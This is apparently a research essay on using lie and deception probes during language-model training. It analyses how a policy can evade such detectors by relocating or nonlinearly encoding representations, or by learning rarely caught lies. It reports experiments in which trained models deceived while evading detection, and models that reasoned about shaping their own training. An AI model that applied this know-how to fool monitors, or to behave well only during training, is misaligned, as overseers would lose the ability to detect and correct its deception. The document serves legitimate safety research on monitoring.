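The same reasoning gives a simple comparison for a policy whose training includes a detector. Let honesty pay 0, and let *g* be the extra reward from misbehaving. The detector has a true positive rate of *q*, and training subtracts a penalty of λ whenever it flags a response. The policy can also misbehave in a way that the detector never flags, at a cost of *e* in lost reward or added KL penalty. The payoffs are

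- honesty: 0
- open misbehaviour: *g* − *q*λ
- evasion: *g* − *e*

Honesty is the agent's best strategy only if *q*λ and *e* are both greater than *g*. The first condition means that the expected penalty exceeds the gain from misbehaving. The second is a version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition, since it requires that no activity that takes less effort satisfies the detector equally well. The table shows four cases with *q* = 0.8.

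| *g* | λ | *e* | Open misbehaviour | Evasion | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.4 | −1.4 | +0.6 | Evasion |
| 1 | 10 | 0.4 | −7 | +0.6 | Evasion |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.4 | −2.1 | −0.1 | Honesty |
| 1 | 3 | 1.2 | −1.4 | −0.2 | Honesty |

In the first case, a penalty of 3 is more than enough to deter open misbehaviour. Raising it to 10 changes nothing for a policy that evades the detector. Developers can instead make honest success easier, which should lower *g*, since a policy gains less from cheating on a task it can already do. Experiments with easier tasks, or with scarce legitimate reward, can test whether it does. Developers can also make evasion harder, which raises *e*.

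False positives make honesty less attractive. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest responses, a penalty of 3 lowers the payoff of honesty from 0 to −0.15. Evasion, which has a payoff of −0.1 in the third case, would then be the best choice, and a larger penalty would widen the gap. With a false positive rate of 1%, the payoff of honesty is −0.03, so honesty is still the best choice. A large penalty is therefore safe only if the detector rarely flags honest responses.

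The comparison treats evasion as all or nothing and assumes that training finds the best option. A policy might instead lower its chance of detection gradually, or never try the option with the highest payoff.

### Causal features in activations

Góis and colleagues' results suggest that a probe should read something that helps cause misbehaviour. In activations, this would be a representation that the model needs in order to misbehave. If the policy could lower the probe's score only by losing that representation, lowering the score would also stop the misbehaviour, and *e* would be high.

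An accurate probe may rely on different features from the ones that most affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of separate features, and ranked these features first by how closely they matched the probe's weights and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

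They then removed features that ranked high on both lists, which changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's reading. This suggests that a policy could change much of the probe's reading while mostly giving the same answers, so *e* could be low. The gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. They also studied only one model and one main probe.

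Other work supports this. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports a gap between detecting deception and controlling it. In *Position* (2026), existing deception probes often flagged honest texts that shared surface features with deceptive ones.

A useful representation would also have to be unnecessary for honest behaviour. Knowledge of the truth fails this test, because a model needs it both to tell the truth and to lie reliably. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained models to report a secret bit correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. One trained model lied to the rival every time, yet a linear probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals could still read the true bit from its activations with an AUC of 1.000. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006, because the true bit and the required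 answer are always the same in those conversations. The prompt stated the bit, so the first probe may only have read a copy of it.

Similarly, a model has to recognize a harmful request to refuse it, as *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out. Penalizing every internal sign of harmfulness could therefore discourage refusals. It would be better to penalize something closer to the decision to comply or to lie, if researchers can find it.

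### Can a needed representation change its form?

Even if a policy can't lie without the information a probe detects, it could encode that information in a way the probe misses. Similarly, a borrower who needs an income could have it paid into an account that the bank doesn't check.

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested this first in a small linear network. The network predicted a target from several inputs, one of which the researchers didn't want it to use. They found the direction in the activations that carried this input, removed it permanently and continued training. They proved that the old encoding then stays frozen, while a new one immediately starts to grow along a direction the next layer already reads. In their simulation, the correlation between the unwanted input and the activations along that direction rose from 0.02 to 0.61. In deeper networks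 with residual connections, which carry activations forward from layer to layer, training gives every layer before the removal the same push to restore the input.

The new encoding initially grows in proportion to how much the unwanted input would improve the predictions. This complicates the idea of a causal feature, because the more a representation improves the model's predictions, the harder training pushes to rebuild it where the probe doesn't read.

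Finding the new direction and removing it again can help, but the result depends on how often this is done. When Fel and colleagues did it at intervals of 20 steps or more in a small nonlinear network, the network rebuilt a linear encoding each time that a new linear probe could read well. At intervals of 10 steps or fewer, linear probes found almost nothing, but the network was still 80% accurate. That was close to the 80.6% possible with the unwanted input and well above the 65.2% possible without it.

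The network had learned to store the unwanted input roughly as a product with another feature. High and low values of the input then produced the same average activations and differed only in how the activations varied together, which a linear probe can't detect. A nonlinear probe could still read the input almost perfectly. The network needed a later nonlinear layer to decode the product, and when the researchers left that layer out, accuracy fell to 50%. They ran this experiment with only one random seed.

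They recommend checking a trained model in five steps: reuse the original probe, refit a linear probe, fit a nonlinear probe, try other layers, and use a different model to judge the input or output. The first three steps distinguish the following cases.

| What happened to the concept | Original probe | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| It moved to a new direction | Fails | Works | Works |
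| It moved into a nonlinear code | Fails | Fails | Works |
| It disappeared from the layer | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Larger models show some of the same changes. In one run with the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct, Fel and colleagues let gradients flow through a probe for harmfulness. After 400 updates, the original probe's AUC was 0.30, worse than guessing, while new linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. In an image classifier, they removed all linear information about the background at one layer. A nonlinear probe could still detect the background at that layer, and linear probes could detect it again within two layers.

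Even when a representation is essential to misbehaviour, *e* can be low, because the policy may only have to move the representation. Evading a detector that can follow such moves is probably harder, because the policy then has to learn both a nonlinear code and a way to decode it.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found a case where a model apparently didn't find a substitute. Training a model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf identified a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and removed them from the activations throughout this kind of training. The share of misaligned answers on unrelated subjects fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the share at 27.5%.

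The model also failed to learn the bad advice itself, and its score for following the training examples fell from 0.902 to 0. This fits the idea that the behaviour needed those directions, but the intervention may also have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, misaligned answers fell by just 36%, so the trained model may have had other ways to produce them. If so, a probe that reads a needed representation would protect better against misbehaviour a policy hasn't learned yet than against misbehaviour it already has.

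## Does a model in training behave like a strategic agent?

A college applicant can read the admission rule, compare studying with cheating and choose whichever serves them better. Training instead adjusts a policy's weights in many small steps, each meant to raise the reward or lower the loss a little, without the policy comparing its options. The result can still resemble an applicant's best response. How close the resemblance is depends on how the probe's output enters the weight updates, how strong the KL penalty is and which responses the policy happens to produce.

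### Matching the theory to training

Every row of this table is an inference.

| In the theory | In training with a probe | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The designer moves first | The developer fits a probe and freezes it | Good, until the developer refits the probe |
| Agents | The policy's possible responses | Loose, because one set of weights produces them all |
| Features | The activations the probe reads | Good |
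| Manipulation cost | Lost reward plus KL penalty | Good for changes in text, poor for changes in activations |
| Agents know the rule | Training receives gradients or rewards from the probe | Depends on which of the two it receives |
| Best response | The policy at the end of training | Loose, because training searches locally |

Developers who freeze a probe before training commit first, as Jury does in Hardt and colleagues' game. But Jury works out how the agents will react before choosing a classifier. A developer who fits a probe to the model's responses from before training is more like the college that ignores gaming and sets its threshold at 0.5.

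Local search can miss a best response. In the college example, an applicant with a natural score of 0.4 gains 1 by moving to 0.5, at a cost of 0.5. Moving only to 0.45 has a cost of 0.25 and gains nothing. A person can see that the full move is worthwhile, but a search that accepts only small improvements stays at 0.4. The theory may therefore predict more gaming than training produces, although a policy that samples its responses at random will sometimes reach 0.5 anyway.

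The policy also need not know that a detector exists. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on it. His example of hacking without seeking is a game-playing agent that steered its boat in circles to collect points but had no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking, for instance if it considers faking a test result, reasons that a grader would probably notice, and does the task properly. That model resembles the theory's agents, which a good enough classifier can deter. The game-playing agent resembles them only in its results, because it scored highly while racing badly. A policy could come to evade a probe in the same way.

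In the theory, each agent responds to its own incentives. A model's responses to different prompts can't adjust independently in this way, because a change to the weights that affects one response affects others too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) demonstrated this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training prompt included an answer supposedly suggested by another person, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test questions. By the same mechanism, a way of evading a probe, or honesty, could spread from prompts where it is rewarded to prompts where it isn't.

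In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes that the unit of analysis should be the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the model that influences its actions. Training increases the influence of some patterns and reduces that of others. On this view, the "agents" that compete when a probe is used in training are habits such as "check the facts" or "phrase the lie as a question", each of which affects many responses.

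### When gradients flow through the probe

A probe's score is *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *c*), where *h* stands for the activations and *w* for the probe's weights. The slope of σ at any point is *p*(1 − *p*), so a small change in *h* changes the score by *p*(1 − *p*)*w* times that change. If the loss contains the term λ*p*(*h*), and θ stands for the language model's weights, the chain rule gives

gradient of λ*p*(*h*) = λ × *p*(1 − *p*) × *w* · (change in *h* per unit change in θ)

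Every factor on the right concerns the activations, and none depends on whether the text is toxic or false, so training can lower this term by shifting *h* against *w* without changing the model's output. To bring a score down from 0.9 to 0.1, *w*·*h* has to fall by about 4.4. If *w* has a length of 2, the activations need to move by 2.2 against *w* and can stay the same in every other direction.

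The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also determines which responses get the largest gradient. It is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 at a score of 0.99, so the gradient is about 25 times larger for a borderline response than for one the probe flags with near certainty.

Wehner and Fritz used this kind of loss to fine-tune a model on toxic comments. The comments were fixed, so the model could lower a comment's score only by changing its activations. The hope was that these changes would carry over to what the model wrote, but they did so only slightly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%. With the probe term added, the share was 35%, or three fewer toxic replies on a test of 100 prompts. The probes used in training had an AUC of 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 0.942 and 0.958 when they were part of the loss. Newly fitted probes reached 0.957 to 0.973.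 This is what one would expect if the activations had moved a little away from the old probes while still encoding toxicity, but Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once.

Training with gradients through the probe also comes close to meeting the theory's assumption that agents know the rule. For each response, the gradient of the loss term gives the direction to change every activation the probe reads in order to lower the loss, while a reward gives only one number.

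### When the probe only sets a reward

Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO use only that number. Let π(*y*) be the probability of response *y* and *R*(*y*) its reward. The expected reward is the sum of π(*y*)*R*(*y*) over all responses. If each *R*(*y*) is a fixed number, only the probabilities change with the weights. The gradient of π(*y*) equals π(*y*) times the gradient of log π(*y*), so

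gradient of expected reward = average of *R*(*y*) × gradient of log π(*y*)

where the average is over the policy's own responses. This is the policy gradient. The probe's weights *w* appear nowhere in it, and the update would be the same if a person had typed in the rewards by hand.

There is a catch in the assumption that *R*(*y*) is fixed. A probe's score for the same text changes when the model's activations change, so the complete derivative has a second part:

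complete gradient = average of *R*(*y*) × gradient of log π(*y*) + average of the gradient of *R*(*y*)

Policy-gradient methods leave out the second part. With a penalty of λ*p*(*h*), the omitted part is the gradient through the activations that a loss term would supply, with the sign reversed because training maximizes reward and minimizes loss. If one lie scores 0.8 and a different lie scores 0.2, training can make the second more common. But it can't compare two ways of representing the same lie, because at any one step each text has only one set of activations and one score.

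This limits how a policy can learn to obfuscate but doesn't rule it out. Activations depend on all the words the policy has written so far, so it could learn to open with a sentence that lowers the probe's score on the lie that follows. But whatever it learns has to show up in the text.

Soubki and colleagues derive an equation that separates the two ways an average score can fall. They define a trait as anything one can score for a given prompt and response, such as agreement with a suggestion or the strength of a feature in the activations. Let ω be a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

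change in average score = covariance of ω and the old score + average of ω × change in score

The first part, selection, measures how far the update moved probability towards high-scoring or low-scoring responses. The second, transmission, measures how much the scores of the same responses changed. Biologists call this decomposition the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes between generations.

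Suppose half of a policy's responses are lies, and a probe scores lies at 0.8 and truths at 0.2, for an average of 0.5. After an update, 40% of responses are lies, and the probe scores lies at 0.7 and truths still at 0.2, so the average falls to 0.40. With the old scores, the average would have fallen to 0.44, so selection accounts for 0.06 of the drop. Transmission, the change in how the probe scores lies, accounts for the other 0.04 and doesn't reflect any change in honesty. Selection can also lower the average without any gain in honesty, if the policy switches to lies that score lower.

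A policy gradient pushes only on selection, but it can also cause transmission. The weights that determine the next token also determine the activations, so an update that makes a response more probable changes the activations for many texts. These changes aren't aimed at the probe, and they may raise its score, lower it or blur the difference between lies and truths. Such representation drift can occur without a detector. When Wehner and Fritz ran DPO with preferences from a classifier that read only the text, toxicity probes not used in training had an AUC of 0.866 afterwards, and newly fitted ones reached only 0.770. With preferences from a single probe, these AUCs were 0.938 and 0.926, and the probe that chose the preferences had an AUC of 0.977. DPO sends no gradient through the probe or the classifier, so the larger drop in AUC with the classifier can't come from direct pressure on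 the activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from probe scores encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads. They ran each version only once, so the gap could also be due to chance.

Soubki and colleagues designed their activation tests so that transmission couldn't occur. They measured the trait at one layer and trained only the layers above it, so a given text always produced the same activations at that layer. Their experiments therefore confirm that selection predicts how traits spread, but can't measure how large transmission is in ordinary training.

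### Loops that do not close

Yudkowsky's warning about optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts assumes that training can reshape the thoughts the detector reads. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026), Steven Byrnes accepts the warning for language models but argues that it doesn't hold for every learning system, with the human brain as his counterexample. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must somehow read beliefs, much as a probe reads activations. Yet people don't generally stop believing bad news about their friends to avoid that feeling.

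Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs from desires. In his simplified model, beliefs improve by predicting what will happen, and desires assign a value to each thought or plan. The reading of the beliefs affects the reward, but the reward updates only the desires, which don't directly change the beliefs. In his words, "the loop doesn't close". A language model has no such division, since the same training updates all its weights.

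Byrnes corrected himself on 13 February. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans and a probe detects only one. No gradient would have created the undetected plan, but if the system carries it out by chance, the system earns a higher reward, and learning makes that plan more common. A plan that only partly avoids detection could also earn a slightly higher reward and lead the system step by step to full evasion. Byrnes still considers the brain-like design much less obviously doomed, because rewards can't directly alter the structure of its beliefs.

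His correction describes what the policy gradient does in a language model. A model that learns from a probe's reward therefore falls between his two cases. No gradient flows through the probe, as in the brain-like design, but the reward changes the weights that produce the activations. Training only the layers above the probe, as Soubki and colleagues did to measure traits, would bring it closer to Byrnes's design. The probe's score for a given text would then stay fixed, and a loss term on that score would have no gradient. The policy could still learn lies that happen to score low, and freezing so many layers might make it learn its intended task less well.

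A commenter on the post suggested gradient routing, which restricts certain updates to chosen parts of a network. Updates from a probe's reward would change only weights responsible for desires. The commenter pointed out that such weights may not exist, and that creating them might make the model less capable.

### The KL penalty as a manipulation cost

Under reinforcement learning, the KL penalty plays the part of a manipulation cost. The best policy under this penalty reweights the reference model, π_ref, according to reward:

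π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) × e^(*R*(*y*)/β)

Suppose a lie the probe misses earns 1 more reward than the truth, and the reference model tells one such lie for every 1,000 truths. The best policy multiplies that ratio of lies to truths by e^(1/β).

| β | Undetected lies per 1,000 truths |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 148 |
| 0.145 | 990 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 |

Lies outnumber truths when e^(1/β) exceeds 1,000, or when β is below about 0.145. At β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22 to 1. Cundy and Gleave's experiments with different values of β test this prediction.

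The same calculation shows how much extra reward a response needs to overtake the truth. If the reference model makes the response *r* times rarer than the truth, the extra reward must exceed β × ln(*r*). At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.69 for a lie that is 1,000 times rarer and 1.38 for one that is a million times rarer. Making the first lie another thousand times rarer only doubles the threshold, so a reference model that seldom lies offers less protection than its record suggests. Doubling β also doubles the threshold.

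An applicant who would lose more than they gain by gaming the rule doesn't game it, whereas the best policy under a KL penalty shifts gradually. At β = 0.2, the lie that is 1,000 times rarer incurs a penalty of 1.38 and gains only 1, but the best policy still produces it in about 13% of these responses.

The cost also varies from lie to lie. On one prompt, the reference model may produce one undetected lie for every 10 truths, which at β = 0.1 gives a cost of 0.23. On another, it may produce one for every 100,000, which gives a cost of 1.15. Unequal costs like these make a classifier lose information, and they should be common because a language model's probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude. Shifting the probe's threshold after training should therefore rarely be enough to make up for the loss.

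All this applies to the text a policy writes. The KL divergence depends on the probabilities of responses, not on the activations that produce them, so a loss term that changes the activations but not the probabilities doesn't raise the KL penalty. The language-modelling term in Wehner and Fritz's loss has the same limitation, because it also depends only on token probabilities. A larger β should therefore discourage obfuscation when a probe sets rewards, but do little when gradients flow through the probe.

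### What limited exploration changes

The formula for the best policy covers every possible response, including ones the policy never produces in training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that a reward can only evaluate behaviour that exploration produces. Soubki and colleagues illustrated this with a simplified policy that chose among 16 responses to each of 512 prompts. A trait that correlated with high reward became more common even though the reward didn't depend on it, but training couldn't increase the trait if no response had it.

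A language model gives almost every response some probability, so in practice the number of samples limits which responses training can find. Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic runs had 100 updates, each with 16 questions and 8 responses per question, for a total of 12,800 responses. An undetected lie that makes up one response in 1,000 would appear about 13 times in such a run. One that makes up one in a million would have about a 1% chance of appearing. The best policy at β = 0.05 would give that rarer lie about 485 times the probability of the truth, but training would most likely never find it.

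GRPO partly compensates for rarity by giving rare successes a larger advantage. If half the responses in a group get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each success has an advantage of +1. If only one response in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65. So when a rare lie passes and the rest of its group fails, GRPO reinforces it strongly.

The form of the penalty also affects what training can find. Suppose a lie escapes the probe only if the policy changes both its wording and its opening sentence, and each change occurs in one lie in 1,000. If the changes are independent, they occur together in one lie in a million. If the penalty is a fixed amount for any score above a threshold, neither change alone reduces it. If the penalty is proportional to the score, either change alone might reduce it a little. Training would then make that change common, and the two would occur together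 in about one lie in 1,000. A proportional penalty therefore gives training more information about how to make the policy honest, but also about how to evade the probe.

Where the policy starts matters as well. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* lists "rich-get-richer dynamics" among the effects of a policy's starting point. A simple policy shows how these can arise. It has one adjustable number for each of three strategies, which sets how likely that strategy is, and no KL penalty. A policy-gradient step changes each number in proportion to

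probability of the strategy × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose 90% of responses are lies that the probe flags, with a reward of 0. Another 9% are truths and 1% are undetected lies, both with a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.1. If the push on each type of response is its frequency times the gap between its reward and the average, truths get 0.081 and undetected lies get 0.009. Truths get the larger push because the policy samples them more often. Even if undetected lies had a reward of 2, truths would at first get about four times the push. But as truths became more common, the average reward would approach 1 and their push would fade, while undetected lies would keep gaining.

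With the same probe and rewards, a short training run could produce an honest model and a longer run could produce an evasive one. The formula for the best policy describes only where training would end if it ran long enough and sampled widely enough. A model that is already mostly honest has a head start toward honesty that can't be seen from the payoffs alone.

### Which traits spread

Researchers have recently begun to measure these pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research designed it to replace verbal arguments about what training favours with quantities that people can compare and test, and they checked it on several reinforcement learning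 pipelines.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one such trait, reward-seeking, and suggests that more varied training makes it more likely to emerge. The less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start of training, the more varied the training has to be before such reasoning takes over. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required variety by an approximately constant factor.

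Applying this to probes is again an inference, but it suggests that varied training should discourage narrow tricks and could still produce either honesty or general evasion. If a developer uses the same probe in 50 different environments, a trick that fools it in only one of them gets rewarded in about 2% of the training. A way of phrasing lies that lowers the probe's score everywhere gets rewarded throughout, and so does honesty if the tasks can be done honestly.

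The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took models from different stages of training, taught them that their grader rewarded something different from what some other authority wanted, and found that later versions followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

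### Policies that consider their own training

The policy gradient credits a response only with its own reward, not with its effect on later detectors. It therefore gives a policy no incentive to accept a lower reward now in order to mislead the developer later, as a person might.

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies agents who do look ahead. A designer who doesn't know the agents' payoffs has to learn from their behaviour, and an agent who expects to be judged again may act against its immediate interest to mislead the designer. The proposed remedy is for the designer to delay its response, though this also slows its learning. If payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1, the agent values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, and the designer waits *D* rounds before using what it observes, then the agent never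 gains by giving up more than δ^*D* / (1 − δ) now. With δ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, this is about 0.05, so the agent behaves almost as if it weren't looking ahead.

Some language models now reason in ways that resemble a strategic agent's. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, unprompted, that developers might train on its outputs and so reinforce its behavior. In the paper's examples, the model seems to believe that the goals it is protecting are the ones its developers want. But a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and pursue those goals afterwards. A model might arrive at this plan by reasoning, even if the policy gradient didn't create it. A developer who refits a probe on such a model's responses would then be learning from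 an agent with a reason to mislead.

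## When does a lie detector in the training labels produce honesty, and when evasion?

A policy can learn to evade a probe without planning to if it sometimes produces lies the probe misses and training rewards those lies. Cundy and Gleave set up training in which both conditions held. Their labelling scheme rewarded an undetected lie more than a truthful answer, so the highest-scoring policy lied and evaded the detector. They then varied the detector, the training algorithm and the KL penalty to see which combinations still produced honest models.

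### The experiment

In their method, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), the probe only decides whether the expensive reviewer or the cheap labeller judges a response.

To test the method, Cundy and Gleave used commercial language models to write DolusChat, a set of 65,000 conversations. In each one, an AI assistant has a role and several facts, at least one of them sensitive, and a user asks about the sensitive information. In one example, an app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Every conversation comes with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that directly contradicts the facts in the prompt.

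They set aside 5% of the conversations to fit the probe and another 5% for the final tests, which left 58,500 for training. Most runs used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model on which the probe had an AUC of 0.993. They simulated both kinds of labeller by giving each response a fixed reward.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Undetected lie | 2 |
| Truthful answer | 1 |
| Detected lie | −1 |

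If two responses differ in reward by *d*, a simulated labeller picks the one with the higher reward with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). An undetected lie therefore beat the truthful answer in 73% of comparisons, and a detected lie beat it in 12%. Cundy and Gleave's paper gives 5% for detected lies, but the formula yields 12%. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) also use 12% in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a follow-up with larger models.

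Cundy and Gleave produced the reference model by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. DPO then trained that model directly on the labelled pairs. GRPO needs a score for every new response, so they first trained a reward model to score responses in line with the labels. The reward model is a copy of the language model that outputs a single number. The GRPO policy then generated about 150,000 responses in groups of eight, and the reward model scored them.

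GPT-4o judged which of the trained policies' responses were deceptive and agreed with human judges 91% of the time. Cundy and Gleave computed the detector's scores by running each response through the original model, not the trained policy, and reading the activations. The same text therefore always got the same score, and a policy could lower its score only by writing something different. In the terms of the Price equation, the results measure selection and leave out transmission. This probably made little difference, because when Hollinsworth and colleagues refitted the probe on the trained policies' own activations, the rates of undetected deception changed no more than they varied between runs.

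### Which policies lied

With GRPO, the outcome changed abruptly with the detector's TPR. At TPRs above 90%, the policies were mostly honest. At TPRs below about 75%, they deceived in more than 85% of their responses and nearly always evaded the detector used in training. Elsewhere in the paper, Cundy and Gleave put the switch nearer to 60%, so the exact threshold is uncertain. With DPO, deception rose only gradually as the TPR fell, and stayed under 25% at realistic TPRs.

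They looked more closely at three policies, using the same 100 prompts for each.

| Algorithm | Detector's TPR | Responses that were lies | Detector scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | Much like those of honest answers in the dataset |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% | Almost all below the threshold, but many well above those of honest answers |
| DPO | 82% | 15% | Higher than those of honest answers |

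The GRPO policy that lied in 93% of its responses had learned to stay under the threshold but could still be distinguished from an honest model. A lower threshold could have caught many of its lies, though with more false alarms. Strategic classification theory predicts this kind of repairable damage when all lies are about equally easy to disguise. Lowering the threshold would have helped less with the DPO policy, because it would also have flagged many of the truthful responses, which made up 85% of that policy's output.

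The KL penalty, whose strength is set by β, mattered most when the detector was weak. When the detector's true positive rate (TPR) was about 68%, roughly 90% of the GRPO policy's responses were undetected lies at β below 0.05. As β rose from 0 to 0.5, the deception rate fell from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. When the TPR was about 91%, changing β had much less effect. At very low β, the responses also became formulaic, which a developer would probably notice.

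### Why the average lie does not pay

If the detector catches a share *q* of lies, the average lie earns

−1 × *q* + 2 × (1 − *q*) = 2 − 3*q*

Cundy and Gleave use this expression to show why a detector is worth having. Suppose 10% of 120,000 responses are lies, and the developer fits a probe that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of truths. Fitting the probe and reviewing everything it flags takes about 18,000 expensive reviews, and lies receive an average reward of −0.4. If the developer used those reviews for random spot checks instead, they would catch only 15% of lies, and lies would receive an average reward of about 1.5, which is more than truthful responses receive.

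The expression also implies a threshold, though this inference goes beyond the paper. A truthful answer earns 1, so lying beats honesty only if 2 − 3*q* is greater than 1, or *q* is below one third. (This matches the earlier comparison of honesty, open misbehaviour and evasion, with a gain from misbehaving of 1 and a penalty of 3.) A learner trained only on the labels would switch to honesty at a slightly higher *q*, about 38%, because labellers prefer the lie in about 73% − 61% × *q* of comparisons, which falls below half at that point.

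GRPO policies lied at TPRs far above either figure. At a TPR of 57%, the average lie in the dataset earns a reward of 0.29, yet the policy lied in 93% of its responses. Its lies must have been harder to detect than average, because a lie earns more than the truth only if it is caught less than a third of the time. Almost all of the policy's lies scored below the detector's threshold.

Suppose the detector catches half of all lies 90% of the time and the other half 24% of the time, for a TPR of 57%. The easily caught lies earn an average reward of −0.7, and the others earn 1.28. Telling the truth is then better than picking lies at random, but worse than telling only the rarely caught lies. A strategic agent that knew the detector would tell only those lies, and GRPO learned to do the same by trying many responses and repeating the ones that scored well.

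DPO has little opportunity to search for lies that evade the detector. The dataset has only one lie per question, so DPO can't compare two lies in answer to the same question and can't easily learn what makes one more likely to evade the detector. It can learn that labellers usually prefer the truth. At a TPR of 82%, a policy that lied as often as labellers preferred lies would lie 23% of the time, and the DPO policy lied 15% of the time. Cundy and Gleave likewise conclude that DPO may be largely unable to tailor its responses to the detector.

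The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't rule out alternatives, since DPO and GRPO differ in other ways, including GRPO's use of a reward model. The one-third threshold is untested. Even at its strictest setting, the detector caught about 35% of lies, which is above the threshold, so no experiment shows what DPO would do when the average lie is advantageous.

### How the policy learns what the detector misses

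In Hardt and colleagues' game, every agent knows the classifier. A GRPO policy in this experiment gets information about the detector only through the scores of a reward model trained on labels that the detector shaped. If the reward model can't distinguish detected lies from undetected ones, its scores give the policy no signal to favor either.

A high TPR makes that distinction harder to learn. A detector with a TPR of 68% misses about 18,700 of the 58,500 lies in the training data, while one with a TPR of 91% misses only about 5,300. To test the effect of a better-informed reward model, Cundy and Gleave trained one directly on the true rewards instead of the noisy preferences. Policies trained with it kept lying at higher TPRs than the others did.

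At a TPR of 88%, this reward model recognized about 35% of the undetected lies, and the policy lied in about 25% of its responses. At a TPR of 70%, the reward model recognized 55% and the policy lied in 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest gain in recognition explains such a large increase in lying. One possible reason it could, again an inference, comes from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to lie or tell the truth, and β is 0.1. The best policy then lies 12% of the time if the average lie available to it earns 0.2 less reward than the truth, and 88% of the time if it earns 0.2 more. A small improvement in the reward model could therefore shift a policy from mostly honest to mostly deceptive.

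The follow-up supports the idea that the reward model carries the information. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how often each reward model scored an undetected lie above an honest answer. Policies lied more when their reward models did this more often, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.94 depending on the model. Reward models did this less often when the detector had a higher true positive rate.

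### Comparing the KL results with the formula

The formula for the best policy gets the direction right, since deception did fall as β rose at a TPR of 68%.

This account fits the results less well at a TPR of 91%. An undetected lie still earns 1 more than the truth there. Such lies are about 3.6 times rarer among the dataset's lies, but if they are also 3.6 times rarer in the reference model, the extra penalty for using them, β × ln(3.6), is only 0.13 at β = 0.1. Lowering β should therefore still have produced a deceptive policy, but it had much less effect than that. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model hadn't learned to reward the few undetected lies. If so, a large β protects honesty by penalizing the policy for using rare lies, even when the reward model has learned to reward them, while a high TPR keeps the reward model from learning to do so. A reward model that can learn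 from fewer examples could remove the protection that a high TPR gives.

Three features of the training prevent an exact test of the formula. First, GRPO's normalization removes the scale of the rewards. In a group of two, for example, a response that earns 2 gets the same advantage whether the other earns 1 or −1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) prove in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that standard GRPO therefore settles on a policy that differs from the exponential formula. They also show that GRPO's usual penalty behaves differently from the ordinary KL divergence.

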